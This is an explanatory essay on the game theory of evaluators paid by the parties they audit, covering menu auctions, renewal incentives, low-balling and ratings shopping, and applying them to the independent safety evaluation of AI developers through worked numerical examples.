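# When audited parties pay their evaluators: what game theory predicts and whether AI safety evaluation follows it

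## Who pays, who is judged and who relies on the finding?

An evaluator examines a party and reports on it to others. Examples include financial auditors, credit rating agencies, safety inspectors and laboratories that test toys. Often the audited party chooses and pays its own evaluator, an arrangement usually called auditee-pays. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) classified ten American schemes for third-party audits. In six of them, including the audits of company accounts and the testing of children's products, the audited party chose and paid the evaluator. In the other four, a regulator chose and paid the evaluators, who were public inspectors. The companies that build the most advanced AI systems also largely control who tests them, who pays and what the public learns (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective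 Independent Verification Organizations*).

Economists study these markets with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. They ask what an evaluator will report when the party it evaluates pays it, and what would have to change to make the report more accurate.

### A factory and its laboratory

For example, a factory has a legal limit on how much dust its chimney can emit. Once a year the owner pays a laboratory to measure the dust and sign a certificate. The environmental regulator uses the certificate to decide whether the factory may keep running. A bank reads it before lending, and families nearby treat it as a sign that the air is safe.

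The factory is the audited party and the laboratory is the evaluator. The regulator, the bank and the families are relying parties, meaning that they act on the finding but did not pay for it. They have no contract with the laboratory and no say in its fee.

Courts have sometimes held that an evaluator owes a duty to those who rely on its findings, even when the audited party pays it. In 1984 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the accounting firm Arthur Young had to give tax officials its working papers on a client, the corporation Amerada Hess, which had told the firm to refuse. The Court held that an independent auditor takes on a public responsibility beyond its employment by the client, and owes "ultimate allegiance" to creditors, stockholders and the investing public. The ruling did not change who hires and pays a company's auditor.

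The factory closely resembles plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where in 1996 the High Court ordered the more polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) write in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that an auditor there is "chosen by, paid by, and reports to" the plant it audits.

### Why there is an outside evaluator, and why the factory pays it

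The factory owner knows far more about the chimney than any outsider does. The owner could announce the dust level, but the owner of a dirty factory would announce the same level as the owner of a clean one, so outsiders would learn nothing from the announcement.

Economists usually model this problem with a seller and a buyer. *Certification and Market Transparency* (Stahl and Strausz, 2017) uses a model that a few invented numbers can illustrate. Suppose a buyer would pay 100 for a good product and 20 for a bad one, but cannot tell them apart. A good product costs 70 to make, a bad one costs nothing, and half of all sellers have good ones. With no other evidence, the buyer will pay at most the average, 60. That is less than a good product costs to make, so sellers with good products leave the market and only bad products sell, at 20.

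If there is also an honest certifier, a good seller with a certificate can charge 100, so it will pay up to 30 for the test. A bad seller gains nothing from a truthful test and skips it, so buyers learn something even from a missing certificate.

In the model, the same certifier does less good when buyers pay. A bad seller can then ask the high price and hope that nobody checks, since buyers check only some of the time. A certifier paid by buyers also earns most when they are most unsure, so it sets its price to keep them unsure. Stahl and Strausz conclude that the seller should normally buy the certificate.

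Relying parties also have trouble sharing the cost of an evaluation. Suppose a chimney test costs 500, and each of 1,000 nearby households would gain 2 from knowing the result. Together they would gain 2,000, but no household will spend 500 to gain 2, and each would rather read a result that another has bought. Stahl and Strausz note that easy sharing of results strengthens the case for charging the seller. They mention the spread of copying machines as one suggested reason why credit rating agencies stopped charging investors in the 1970s and began charging bond issuers. The factory doesn't have this problem because it is a single party, and its whole business may depend on the certificate. In Gujarat, a plant that fails to submit an audit risks closure and the loss of its water and electricity.

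This case for auditee-pays holds only "as long as certification is truthful", as Stahl and Strausz write in an earlier summary, *Who Should Pay for Certification?* (2011). Their model assumes an honest certifier and does not consider capture. It also assumes that certification is voluntary. If the law requires every factory to file a certificate, a missing one no longer identifies the dirty factories, and much of the advantage of auditee-pays is lost. However, they point out that a seller of bad goods would like to bribe the certifier whoever pays the fee, so charging someone else does not remove the motive.

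### Five powers that usually travel together

"Who pays?" is shorthand for several questions. The factory owner may hold five separate powers over the laboratory, and a reform can remove one and leave the other four.

| Power | What the owner can do with it | What the owner can still do if a regulator takes away this power alone |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the evaluator | Pick a laboratory known for low readings | Haggle over the fee, or delay it until the result is acceptable |
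| Paying it | Offer more for an easy test | Give the work, at whatever fee a central fund pays, to the most lenient laboratory |
| Renewing it | Drop a laboratory that reported a breach | Pick an equally lenient successor |
| Granting access | Set the day of the visit and run the filters that morning | Replace the laboratory after a bad surprise visit |
| Controlling publication | Keep a bad result in a drawer and order another test | Hire a laboratory that will not produce a bad result |

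Limiting how often an auditor can be renewed may do little by itself. In Gujarat, an audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator had to recertify each audit team every two years. The plant still chose and paid the next firm, but it did not control publication, since the auditor sent the report to the regulator as well as to the plant. Even so, Duflo and colleagues found that auditors systematically reported emissions just under the legal standard. Of the six auditee-pays schemes that Raji and colleagues classified, only two required auditors to rotate.

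Audited parties that neither choose nor pay their evaluator can still influence its findings if they control what it examines. Stiftung Warentest, a German consumer organisation, gets most of its income from selling its test results to the public and also receives a state subsidy. According to Stahl and Strausz, it used to order products for its tests directly from the producers, found that they had manipulated the samples, and now buys its test items off the shelf. Raji and colleagues cite a milder case, a study of 205 English hospitals in which patients noticed cleaner wards during inspection periods.

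Raji and colleagues use HireVue, a company that sells software for screening job applicants, to illustrate how an audited company can control publication. HireVue commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA, controlled its scope, announced the results through its own public relations channels and made people sign a nondisclosure agreement before they could read the report. Pymetrics, another hiring-software company, helped frame its auditors' questions. Raji and colleagues conclude that a third-party audit may work no differently from a company checking itself when the audited party chooses and pays the auditor, the audited party sets the scope and access, and the report has few consequences.

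Their comparison of industries puts selection and payment in a single column, which is reasonable because the same party held both powers in every scheme they looked at. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) offers a newer scale that combines selection and payment with organisational separation and access rights. It grades auditors from self-review, through a separate organisation that the audited party pays, up to one that another party appoints and pays and that has enforceable rights of access. A laboratory that the regulator assigns but the factory pays has no obvious place on that scale, and mixed reforms of this kind are among the cheapest to try.

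### Bribery, leniency and honest error

Suppose the chimney's emissions are over the limit but are certified as under it. This could happen in three ways, each of which needs a different remedy.

The owner may have struck a deal with the evaluator. Gao reported in *Samsung, LG investigated as 'Hazegate' scandal festers in South Korea* that the country's environment ministry announced in 2019 that 235 companies had manipulated data on their air pollution since 2015. Korean rules let a firm measure its own emissions or hire a qualified agency to do it. At the Yeosu industrial complex, according to the Asia Business Daily, companies colluded with a measurement agency to falsify the figures. Such a deal is a crime in most places, and because both parties must knowingly take part, either can confess.

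Tacit leniency requires no conversation between the owner and the laboratory. The head of the laboratory knows that strict laboratories lose clients, and so rounds down, repeats a high reading until a lower one turns up, or measures at a quiet hour. The owner offers nothing that a prosecutor could charge as a bribe, but rewards the laboratory with next year's contract. Economists often treat both bribes and unspoken understandings as side contracts, meaning hidden or tacit deals in which the audited party rewards the evaluator for a favourable report. Taking away the owner's ability to reward or punish the laboratory weakens the tacit kind.

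Unconscious bias is harder to address, because the evaluator believes the finding. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, call this "moral seduction": professionals are often unaware how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested something close to this on 139 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms. All judged the same five cases, chosen because the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those who read that the company had hired them approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the others.

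The gap is modest and the cases were hypothetical. But it appeared even though no client existed, no fee was at stake, and the auditors had reason to be on their guard. The consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", and they had recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that had shut down after a criminal conviction. In a second experiment, members of the public advised the buyer or the seller of a company, then gave the researchers a private estimate of its value. They earned three dollars if their estimate was close to that of neutral experts, but the estimates still favoured the side they had advised. Three dollars is a small prize, and a professional who could lose a licence might try harder. But if the result carries over, penalties for false reports will deter this kind of error less than the other two, because people do not expect to be penalised for saying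 what they believe is true.

### What an equilibrium is

An evaluator's incentives are what it stands to gain or lose from each action it could take. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no party can gain by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium can be unfair or inefficient.

Suppose two laboratories, A and B, compete for contracts with ten factories, all slightly over the dust limit. Each contract brings a profit of 1. A laboratory can be strict and report the breach, or lenient and report a pass. Leniency costs a laboratory 2 on average, because it may be exposed and lose its licence. If only one laboratory is lenient, all ten owners hire it. Otherwise, each laboratory gets five contracts.

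| | B is strict | B is lenient |
|---|---|---|
| **A is strict** | A earns 5, B earns 5 | A earns 0, B earns 8 |
| **A is lenient** | A earns 8, B earns 0 | A earns 3, B earns 3 |

If B is strict, A earns 5 by being strict and 8 by being lenient. If B is lenient, A earns 0 by being strict and 3 by being lenient. A earns more by being lenient in both cases, and the same holds for B, so the only equilibrium is for both to be lenient. Each laboratory would earn 5 instead of 3 if both were strict, but neither can bring that about alone.

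Of the five powers, the power to choose the laboratory is the one that leads to leniency in this example. If a central fund paid the laboratories the same fee while the owners went on choosing, every figure in the table would stay the same, and so would the equilibrium. If the owners paid as before but the regulator assigned five factories to each laboratory, a strict laboratory would earn 5 and a lenient one 3, whatever its rival did, so both would turn strict. Raising the cost of leniency from 2 to anything above 5 would have the same effect with no change in who chooses or pays. The example leaves out unconscious bias and bribes, which an owner could still offer to an assigned laboratory.

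An equilibrium favours the payers when it produces the finding they want, whether or not that finding is accurate. In the table, the owners get their passes. The families near the factories have no entry because they pay nobody and no laboratory gains or loses from what happens to them.

Predicting this equilibrium is a claim about incentives, not an accusation against the people who run the laboratories. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, written for medicine, makes the same distinction. It defines a conflict of interest as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" to professional judgment, whether or not the conflict has influenced anyone. The prediction does not require anyone to lower their standards. If the head of laboratory A refuses to be lenient, A earns nothing and closes, B takes over its clients, and the certificates become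 less accurate.

Capture goes further than a conflict of interest. It means that an evaluator or regulator serves the interests of those it is meant to judge. Usage varies a little, and *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) applies "evaluator capture" to the risk that arises when an evaluator depends on revenue from the companies it evaluates. In the stricter sense, a contract that shows who paid the laboratory can establish a conflict of interest but not capture. To establish capture, someone has to check the findings, for instance by sending a second team with no stake in the result to measure the same chimney.

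## What does an evaluator choose when several audited parties bid for its findings?

In the example of the factories and laboratories, each owner dealt with a laboratory separately and could only hire it or drop it. Some evaluators instead make one decision that affects many audited parties. For example, a testing body might set a single pass mark for every company that builds a certain kind of AI system. Each company may then be willing to pay for the pass mark it prefers.

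*Menu Auctions, Resource Allocation, and Economic Influence* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) provides the standard model of this situation. In a menu auction, several payers each offer one decision-maker a list of payments, one for each outcome it might choose. The decision-maker compares the lists, picks an outcome and collects what each payer offered for it. Economists call a decision-maker who serves several payers a common agent. Bernheim and Whinston's examples include waiters whose regular customers tie tips to good service and a government regulator who later takes a lucrative job in the industry. Their companion paper, also published in 1986, adds a brand manager who answers to both a marketing and a finance vice-president.

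Applying the model to evaluators is an interpretation, because none of these people is an auditor. *Menu Auctions Under Asymmetric Information* (Martimort and Stole, 2024) lists the fields that have used the model: international trade, political economy, public finance, auction design, industrial organisation and environmental economics. Auditing is not on the list, and no paper appears to apply the model to it formally. The model fits best where one decision covers several payers, as with a shared standard or test method. A factory's yearly certificate has only one payer, so the auction reduces to a bargain between two parties.

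### Offers, gains and costs

Call the possible outcomes s. If the evaluator chooses s, payer i gains g_i(s), measured in money. Before the choice, payer i offers to pay f_i(s) for each outcome. An offer can be zero but not negative, because the evaluator is free to refuse a deal under which it would have to pay. The evaluator also bears a cost of its own, d(s), which might come from extra work, a damaged reputation or a bad conscience. It chooses the outcome with the highest value of

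f_1(s) + f_2(s) + … − d(s),

and payer i ends up with g_i(s) − f_i(s). The payers make their offers at the same time, without any agreement between them. They know one another's gains and the evaluator's cost, and every offer is binding.

The results also depend on the joint surplus of an outcome, which is the payers' total gain from it minus the evaluator's cost of choosing it. It leaves out the effects on anyone who makes no offer, however large.

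### Two developers and one standard

Suppose one evaluator sets a strict, moderate or lenient safety standard for two AI developers, A and B. With a weaker standard, the developers can release products sooner and more cheaply, but the evaluator loses some credibility and the public suffers more harm. The numbers below are invented.

| | Strict | Moderate | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's gain | 0 | 6 | 8 |
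| B's gain | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| Evaluator's cost | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| **Joint surplus** | **0** | **10** | **11** |
| Harm to the public | 0 | 4 | 20 |
| **Joint surplus minus harm** | **0** | **6** | **−9** |

Suppose A offers 2 for lenient, B offers 3 for lenient, and neither offers anything for strict or moderate. The evaluator gets 0 from strict, −1 from moderate and 5 − 5 = 0 from lenient. It is indifferent between strict and lenient, and the model assumes that it breaks ties in the payers' favour, though either developer could also break the tie by offering slightly more. The evaluator therefore chooses lenient, and A keeps 8 − 2 = 6 while B keeps 8 − 3 = 5.

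This is an equilibrium because neither party nor the evaluator can do better by changing its own choice alone. With B's offer unchanged, if A offers less than 2, the evaluator switches to strict and A gets nothing. A could buy moderate on its own by covering the evaluator's cost of 1, but it would then keep only 6 − 1 = 5. The same holds for B, which keeps 5 now and would keep 5 − 1 = 4 if it bought moderate. The payments total 5, just enough to cover what leniency costs the evaluator, and the standard they buy does harm of 20.

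### Truthful offers

Bernheim and Whinston call offers like these truthful. A truthful payer chooses a profit to keep, n_i, and offers the evaluator any gain above it. Its offer for each outcome s is g_i(s) − n_i, or zero where that would be negative. Between any two outcomes that it pays for, its offers differ by as much as its gains do. A keeps 6, so it offers 0 for strict, 6 − 6 = 0 for moderate and 8 − 6 = 2 for lenient. B keeps 5, so it offers 0, 0 and 3. An equilibrium in which every payer bids like this is a truthful equilibrium. "Truthful" describes only the bids, so an evaluator can publish a false report in a truthful equilibrium.

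Bernheim and Whinston prove three theorems about such bids. Theorem 1 states that whatever the other payers offer, at least one of a payer's best replies is truthful, so a payer loses no profit by bidding truthfully. To prove this, they start with any best reply, keep its offer for the outcome that the evaluator chooses, and replace the other offers with truthful ones. If the evaluator still chooses the same outcome, the payer's profit doesn't change. If the evaluator switches to another outcome, it does so because the payer now offers more for it, and a truthful offer gives the payer the same profit there as before.

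In every truthful equilibrium, the evaluator picks an outcome with the highest joint surplus (Theorem 2). Whenever a payer's offer is above zero, it rises one for one with the payer's gain, so an evaluator that only wants the most money, net of its own cost, in effect adds up the gains of all its payers. Joint surplus is 11 for lenient and 10 for moderate, so the evaluator chooses lenient.

The theorem also limits how the payers and the evaluator can divide the surplus. No payer or group of payers can keep more than its presence adds to the surplus. Without A, the best that B and the evaluator could do together is 4, from moderate, so A can keep at most 11 − 4 = 7. Without B, the best is 5, so B can keep at most 6. Without either of them, the evaluator would choose strict and get 0, so the two can keep at most 11 between them. In a truthful equilibrium the payers keep the most these limits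 allow, which is 11 in total, so together they always pay 16 − 11 = 5. A can pay anywhere from 1 to 3, and B pays the rest.

Theorem 3 covers payers who can discuss their offers but cannot sign a binding agreement. An equilibrium survives these talks if no group of payers can find new offers that all its members prefer and that no smaller group within it would then want to break. Bernheim and Whinston show that every truthful equilibrium survives, and that any other surviving equilibrium gives the payers the same profits as some truthful one.

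The example has an equilibrium that would break down if the developers talked to each other. Suppose each developer offers 0.5 for moderate and nothing for lenient. These offers just cover the evaluator's cost of 1, and A keeps 5.5 while B keeps 4.5. Neither can do better alone, since buying lenient without help costs 5 and leaves a developer with 3. But in one conversation they could work out that sharing the price of lenient would let A keep 6 and B keep 5.

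Such equilibria exist because each payer neglects an option that it expects the other to neglect. In Bernheim and Whinston's example, two bidders compete for an object that a seller can split into two parts. The best division gives each bidder one part, for a total value of 12. But in one equilibrium, both bid 7 for the whole object and nothing for the parts, and the seller gives all of it to one bidder, who values it at 8. In the truthful equilibrium, which is best for the bidders, each gets one part and the seller, who corresponds to the evaluator, collects only 3.

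If the lenient outcome depends on payers coordinating on it, an industry forum where developers discuss the evaluator's standards could matter as much as the size of the fees. This is an inference from the theorem, and nobody seems to have tested it on evaluators.

### Efficient for whom?

Economists call the outcome in Theorem 2 efficient, but this efficiency covers only the active players, meaning the payers and the decision-maker. People who make no offers can suffer losses that the bids don't reflect. In the example, the efficient outcome is the worst of the three once harm to the public is counted. Dixit, Grossman and Helpman (1997) draw this distinction explicitly in *Common Agency and Coordination*, which extends the model to payers whose satisfaction does not rise in proportion to money.

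Suppose the public can also bid, and values moderate at 16 more than lenient and strict at 20 more. Counting the public's gains, moderate has the highest total surplus, so the evaluator chooses it in every truthful equilibrium. The public has to pay only 1, because A, B and the evaluator are together better off by only 1 under lenient than under moderate. The developers now pay a combined 5 for moderate, because the public and the evaluator would together be better off by 5 under strict. The evaluator keeps 5 after its cost of 1, and the developers' combined profit falls from 11 to 6.

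In practice, the public rarely bids, for the same reason that a thousand households fail to buy a chimney test. Dixit and colleagues take it as given that some groups manage to act together and others do not. A regulator could stand in for the missing bidder by making leniency more expensive for the evaluator. The lenient standard costs the evaluator 5, and it loses to the moderate one once that cost exceeds 6. A fine of slightly more than 1 would therefore have the same effect on the standard as the public's offer.

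An evaluator that cares about the public also behaves as if leniency cost it more. Suppose it counts each unit of public harm as a loss of w to itself. Moderate is then worth 10 − 4w and lenient 11 − 20w, and the two are equal when w is 1/16. The evaluator would therefore prefer moderate to lenient if it would give up more than 6.25 cents to spare the public a dollar of harm. It would choose strict only if it would give up more than $2.50.

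Economists have studied this kind of mixed motive mostly in governments. In *Protection For Sale*, Grossman and Helpman (1992) model politicians who set import tariffs while caring about both industry groups' contributions and voters' welfare. Dixit and colleagues show that when the decision-maker's satisfaction rises in proportion to money, as in that model, it maximises a weighted sum of the payers' gains and its own aims. Goldberg and Maggi (1997), in a paper also titled *Protection for Sale*, tested the tariff model and estimated the weights using American trade protection in 1983. They found that the government put between 50 and 88 times as much weight on welfare as on contributions, and called the estimate surprisingly high.

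A weight of 1/16 looks easy to reach next to those numbers. The estimate shows that a decision-maker can take money from interested parties and still give the public a large weight. But it is weak evidence that an evaluator would do so, because a government answers to the voters who pay for its tariffs, while a private testing company has no voters.

Dixit and colleagues also prove that a government with some concern for everyone's welfare makes choices that are efficient for the whole population, including people who don't lobby. A choice is efficient if, with the payments held fixed, no other available policy would make somebody better off and nobody worse off. An efficient choice can still harm the public. In the example, the lenient standard is efficient because returning to moderate would leave A worse off by 2 and B by 3, even though the public would gain 16. An evaluator with a slight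 concern for the public would still avoid harm that benefits nobody. If two lenient standards were equally profitable for the developers and equally costly for the evaluator, it would choose the less harmful one.

### Why two payers buy more leniency than one

If A were the evaluator's only payer, it would buy the moderate standard, because its gain minus the evaluator's cost is 6 − 1 = 5 for moderate and 8 − 5 = 3 for lenient. If B were the only payer, it would also buy moderate, for a net gain of 4 rather than 3. Neither developer alone gains enough from moving to the lenient standard to cover the evaluator's extra cost, but together they do, because the same standard applies to both and they can split the cost.

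Bernheim and Whinston remark that a common agent can help competitors to collude. In their example, which they describe as lawful collusion, manufacturers sell competing products through the same sales agent. Each manufacturer sets its own price and pays the agent a commission on each of its sales, equal to the price minus the production cost. The agent therefore receives the full margin on every extra sale, so it markets the products in the way that yields the largest total profit, as a cartel would. The manufacturers never have to meet or base their commissions on each other's sales. Competition among agents drives the agent's profit towards zero, and the gain goes back to the manufacturers.

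The two developers are in much the same position. Each pays for the standard it likes, and neither mentions the other. Both benefit from a lenient standard whoever pays for it, but in the truthful equilibrium neither leaves the other to pay. Each offer is just large enough that the evaluator would not choose the lenient standard without all of it, so A would lose that standard if it offered 1 less.

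The danger grows with the number of payers if the evaluator's cost stays the same. If a third developer with the same gains as B joins the bidding, moderate is worth 15 and lenient 19. The gap widens from 1 to 4, and the evaluator would reject leniency only if it cost more than 9. Each additional developer like this adds 3 to the gap. In practice the cost might rise too, since a lenient standard for a whole industry attracts more attention than one for two companies.

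Payers also have more influence over the final choice if they can provide a large benefit at little cost to themselves, according to Bernheim and Whinston. For instance, a developer might offer a testing group early use of a new model, which costs the developer little and could be worth a lot to the group. If everything that A and B spent were worth double to the evaluator, moderate would have a value of 2 × 11 − 1 = 21 and lenient 2 × 16 − 5 = 27. Lenient would then lose only if it cost the evaluator more than 11, instead of 6.

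### Rivals for a single award

The developers' interests coincide when a lenient standard helps them both, but conflict when the evaluator has only one prize to give, such as an award for the "safest" system. Suppose the award is worth 8 to A and 6 to B, and the evaluator does not care who gets it. A wins by paying the evaluator 6, the most B would offer, and keeps the remaining 2. If the award were worth 7 to B, A would still win but would pay 7. If it were worth 8 to both, the evaluator would collect the full 8.

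The award in this example goes to the developer that values it most, which need not be the safer one. Suppose now that B's system is safer and that giving the award to A would lose the evaluator credibility worth 3. B then wins the award it deserves, since 6 is more than 8 − 3 = 5. The evaluator's finding is correct, but B still has to pay 5 for it, because A's bid would have been worth that much to the evaluator after the loss of credibility.

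In general, as Bernheim and Whinston point out, the decision-maker's pay rises with the conflict between the bidders. An evaluator's profits are therefore a poor guide to its independence. The evaluator that set a lenient standard for A and B caused harm of 20 and made no profit after its costs, while the one that gave B the award it deserved made a profit of 5.

Dixit and colleagues find an extreme version of this conflict in lobbying for government grants. If one lobby stops paying, the government can cut its grant and give the money to another lobby, which will bid up to a full dollar for each extra dollar it receives. With two or more lobbies, the government ends up with all the gains, while a single lobby faces no such threat and keeps them all. The lobbies would be better off if they all agreed beforehand not to lobby for grants, but each would want to lobby if the others didn't.

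The same reasoning suggests that an industry would welcome a rule against paying for an award if its developers bid against each other for it, but not a rule against buying a lenient standard if they share the cost, because they would gain from the first rule and lose from the second.

### Can anyone make such offers?

Pavan and Calzolari (2010) name three conditions for the usual menu auction: outsiders can verify what the decision-maker chose, everyone knows everyone's preferences, and each payer can credibly commit to its offers. An evaluator's published standard is easy to verify. Commitment is much harder, because few developers would put a payment for leniency in writing, and a court would be unlikely to enforce it. If the evaluator expects A and B to break their promises, it has no reason to accept the downsides of leniency and will choose strict. The prediction therefore depends on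 some substitute for a contract, such as an understanding that a lenient evaluator will be hired again at an ordinary fee. Some later *common agency* models, such as those in *Common Agency with Non-Delegation or Imperfect Commitment* (2023), loosen the commitment condition by allowing for payers that cannot fully bind themselves.

Song (2008), in *Protection for Sale*, also objects to the tariff model's assumption that lobbies offer a full schedule of contributions covering every possible policy. Lobbyists do not usually give politicians such a schedule. This objection has little force in the two-developer example, however, because each developer offers a single payment for a single outcome. It offers nothing for the other outcomes, so it doesn't need to mention them.

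The theorems also assume that each payer cares only about its own payments. Boultzis (2019), in *Truthful Equilibria in Generalized Common Agency Models*, studies cases where one payer's contribution affects another. For instance, B might benefit from A's payment if the evaluator spent the money on tools that made its tests faster for everyone. Boultzis finds that truthful equilibria remain efficient for the players if such side benefits are small. If they are large enough, all the payers may prefer that everyone pay more, and the equilibria can be inefficient.

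Even when commitment is perfect, payers who reward a decision-maker with something other than money may end up in different equilibria. Pavan and Calzolari describe two firms that try to influence trade policy by promising how aggressively they will compete. If each firm can make only one take-it-or-leave-it offer, both protection and free trade are possible equilibrium outcomes. Each firm gets −0.5 under protection and −1.5 under free trade, while the policymaker gets 2 and about 1.83 respectively, so all three prefer protection. Developers reward evaluators with access, publicity and future work as well as cash, so Theorem 2 predicts what they will get less reliably than the arithmetic of the example suggests.

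### When only the evaluator knows its own cost

In the example, A and B know exactly how much leniency costs the evaluator, so they pay only 5. A real developer would have to guess how reluctant an evaluator is to be lenient. Martimort and Stole analyze the case where the decision-maker's preferences are private.

The uncertainty leads each payer to offer less than its full gain for each extra bit of leniency, because raising the offer to win over a reluctant evaluator also means paying more to a willing one, which would have accepted less. Bernheim and Whinston's truthful payer passes on the whole of any increase in its gain, whereas Martimort and Stole's payer first subtracts an allowance for this overpayment and offers nothing if the allowance exceeds the gain.

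One of their worked cases shows the size of the effect. Leniency is now a quantity, q, that the evaluator can set at any level. The evaluator's private reluctance is a number θ, and payers know only that it is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Left alone, the evaluator sets q at λ − θ, where λ is a constant. Each of two payers gains s from each unit of leniency. With private information, and both payers wanting more, the evaluator chooses

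q = λ − θ + 2 × (s − θ),

as long as θ is below s. If θ is above s, the payers have no influence and the last term disappears. The table uses λ = 2 and s = 0.5.

| Leniency chosen | Willing evaluator (θ = 0.2) | Reluctant evaluator (θ = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody pays | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Developers know θ | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Developers do not know θ and bid separately | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Developers do not know θ and bid as one | 2.6 | 1.8 |

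When developers know how reluctant the evaluator is, their money adds 1 to leniency in both columns. When they don't know, it adds 0.6 for the willing evaluator and nothing for the reluctant one. Martimort and Stole call this lost influence an inefficiency, which it is for the players, but it protects a public that bears the harm.

Developers that bid separately hold back more than is good for them. Each makes its own allowance for overpaying the evaluator and ignores the effect on the other, so the allowances add up. *Menu Auctions under Asymmetric Information* (Martimort and Stole, 2025), a revised version of the paper, compares this to the tragedy of the commons, in which herders who share a pasture overgraze it. It adds that the payers' combined influence may vanish as their number grows very large. In the case above, if five developers shared the same total stake, each would gain 0.2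 from a unit of leniency, and even the willing evaluator would ignore them. Under full information, by contrast, dividing a stake among more payers makes no difference.

Even with private information, Martimort and Stole find many equilibria. They concentrate on one they call maximal, in which the evaluator's choice varies smoothly with its reluctance. In others, the payers offer nothing for a middle range of outcomes, and evaluators that would have chosen from that range choose one of its two edges instead. When two payers want opposite things, this can polarise decisions. The evaluator earns more in the maximal equilibrium than in the equilibria with gaps that Martimort and Stole construct, which is one reason to expect the maximal one.

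They also consider a version of the tariff model in which only the government knows how much it cares about welfare. Producers then obtain higher tariffs by acting together than by acting separately, whereas with full information the tariffs would be the same either way. If evaluators behave similarly, a trade association that negotiates with a testing body for all its members would buy more leniency than the members could separately.

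## How can a flat fee buy a favourable finding?

Under many audit contracts, the audited party pays the same fee whether or not the report is favourable. In the menu auction, a payer that offers the same amount for every outcome has no influence on the evaluator's choice, so a flat fee seems to remove the problem.

A flat fee covers only this year's work, and the finding can affect whether the client hires the laboratory again. Suppose renewal would bring the laboratory 20 in expected future profit, and the chance of renewal is 0.9 after a favourable report and 0.5 after a critical one. Its expected future profit is then 0.9 × 20 = 18 after a favourable report and 0.5 × 20 = 10 after a critical one, so a favourable report is worth 8 more to the laboratory even though the fee is the same.

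The reward for leniency is the future profit at stake multiplied by the increase in the chance of renewal. A laboratory therefore gains nothing from leniency if it would lose the client whatever it reported, or if it could immediately replace the client with an equally profitable one.

An auditor gains more from leniency if it also sells the client other services. If the client buys consulting that earns the auditor a profit of 30, and would take both the consulting and the audit to another firm, leniency is worth 0.4 × 50 = 20. In 2000 the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) drafted a rule to stop auditors from selling several kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. Moore and colleagues say the big accounting firms lobbied hard against it, and the final rule only made companies disclose what they paid their auditors for each kind of work. Congress banned much of this consulting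 in 2002, after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, but the ban did not cover tax services.

### Low first fees and later profits

DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor independence, ‘low balling,’ and disclosure regulation*, explained how auditors can compete for clients and still earn future profits from them. This needs explaining because competition ought to push the fee down to the cost of the work, and an auditor that lost a client would then lose nothing.

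Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, set out her argument. An auditor learns about a client during the first audit, so later audits cost it less than they would cost a newcomer. It can therefore charge more than its costs in later years without being undercut. Rival auditors foresee these profits and bid for them, which drives the first year's fee below cost, a practice accountants call low-balling.

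Suppose a company needs audits for two years. An audit costs a new auditor 120 to perform, but only 100 if the auditor also did the previous year's audit. In year 2 a new auditor would charge 120, so the existing auditor can charge the same and earn 20. In year 1 every bidder is new, and each is willing to lose 20 to win the client because the winner can earn it back in year 2.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
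|---|---|---|
| Auditor's cost | 120 | 100 |
| Fee under open bidding | 100 | 120 |
| Profit under open bidding | −20 | 20 |
| Fee if the law bans fees below cost | 120 | 120 |
| Profit under the ban | 0 | 20 |

The company can credibly threaten to leave after year 1, because a newcomer would charge it the same 120. The auditor would lose 20.

American regulators have repeatedly worried that an auditor that starts at a loss will go easy on the client in order to win the money back. DeAngelo argued that the low fee is not what threatens independence. When the auditor writes its first report, it has already lost the 20, and no report can change that. It can still gain or lose the profit in year 2, which is the same with or without the ban. A ban on low first fees would therefore make the company pay more and leave the auditor just as dependent. (A low fee might also tempt an auditor to skimp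 on the work, but that is a different problem.)

DeAngelo also argued that an auditor's other clients discourage leniency, because they may leave if they learn of it. Suppose there is a 1% chance that leniency is discovered and the auditor loses all its other clients, each worth 20. With ten clients, the expected loss is 0.01 × 9 × 20 = 1.8, well below the 8 that leniency is worth. With fifty clients, the expected loss is 9.8, which is more than leniency is worth. She concluded that large audit firms are more independent than small ones.

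Simunic and Stein called the argument mechanistic and noted that nobody had shown auditors' costs to fall much with experience of a client. Their objection weakens the account of first-year fees more than the renewal threat, since profit from any other source would give the client the same hold over the auditor. The evidence on size is mixed. Arthur Andersen was one of the largest firms in the world when, according to Moore and colleagues, regulators found that it had conspired to hide accurate figures about its client Waste Management. But *Does Size Matter?* (2000) found that auditors reported more conservatively on their larger clients, whose loss would hurt them most. Among companies in financial trouble, the larger ones were more likely to get a public warning that they might not survive.

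### Picking the best of several honest results

An audited party can also get a flattering result by ordering several assessments and publishing only the best, even if every evaluator is honest and does not care about being rehired. This practice is known as ratings shopping.

Each honest reading contains some error. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero, the best of three readings is on average about 0.85 standard deviations too favourable. The last column of the table applies this to a chimney whose true emissions are half a standard deviation over the limit.

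| Honest readings taken | Average error of the best one, in standard deviations | Chance of at least one pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 31% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 52% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 67% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 84% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 98% |

A reader can subtract the 0.85 only if they know that the owner took exactly three readings and published the best. Even then, the corrected figure is less accurate than the average of all three would have been.

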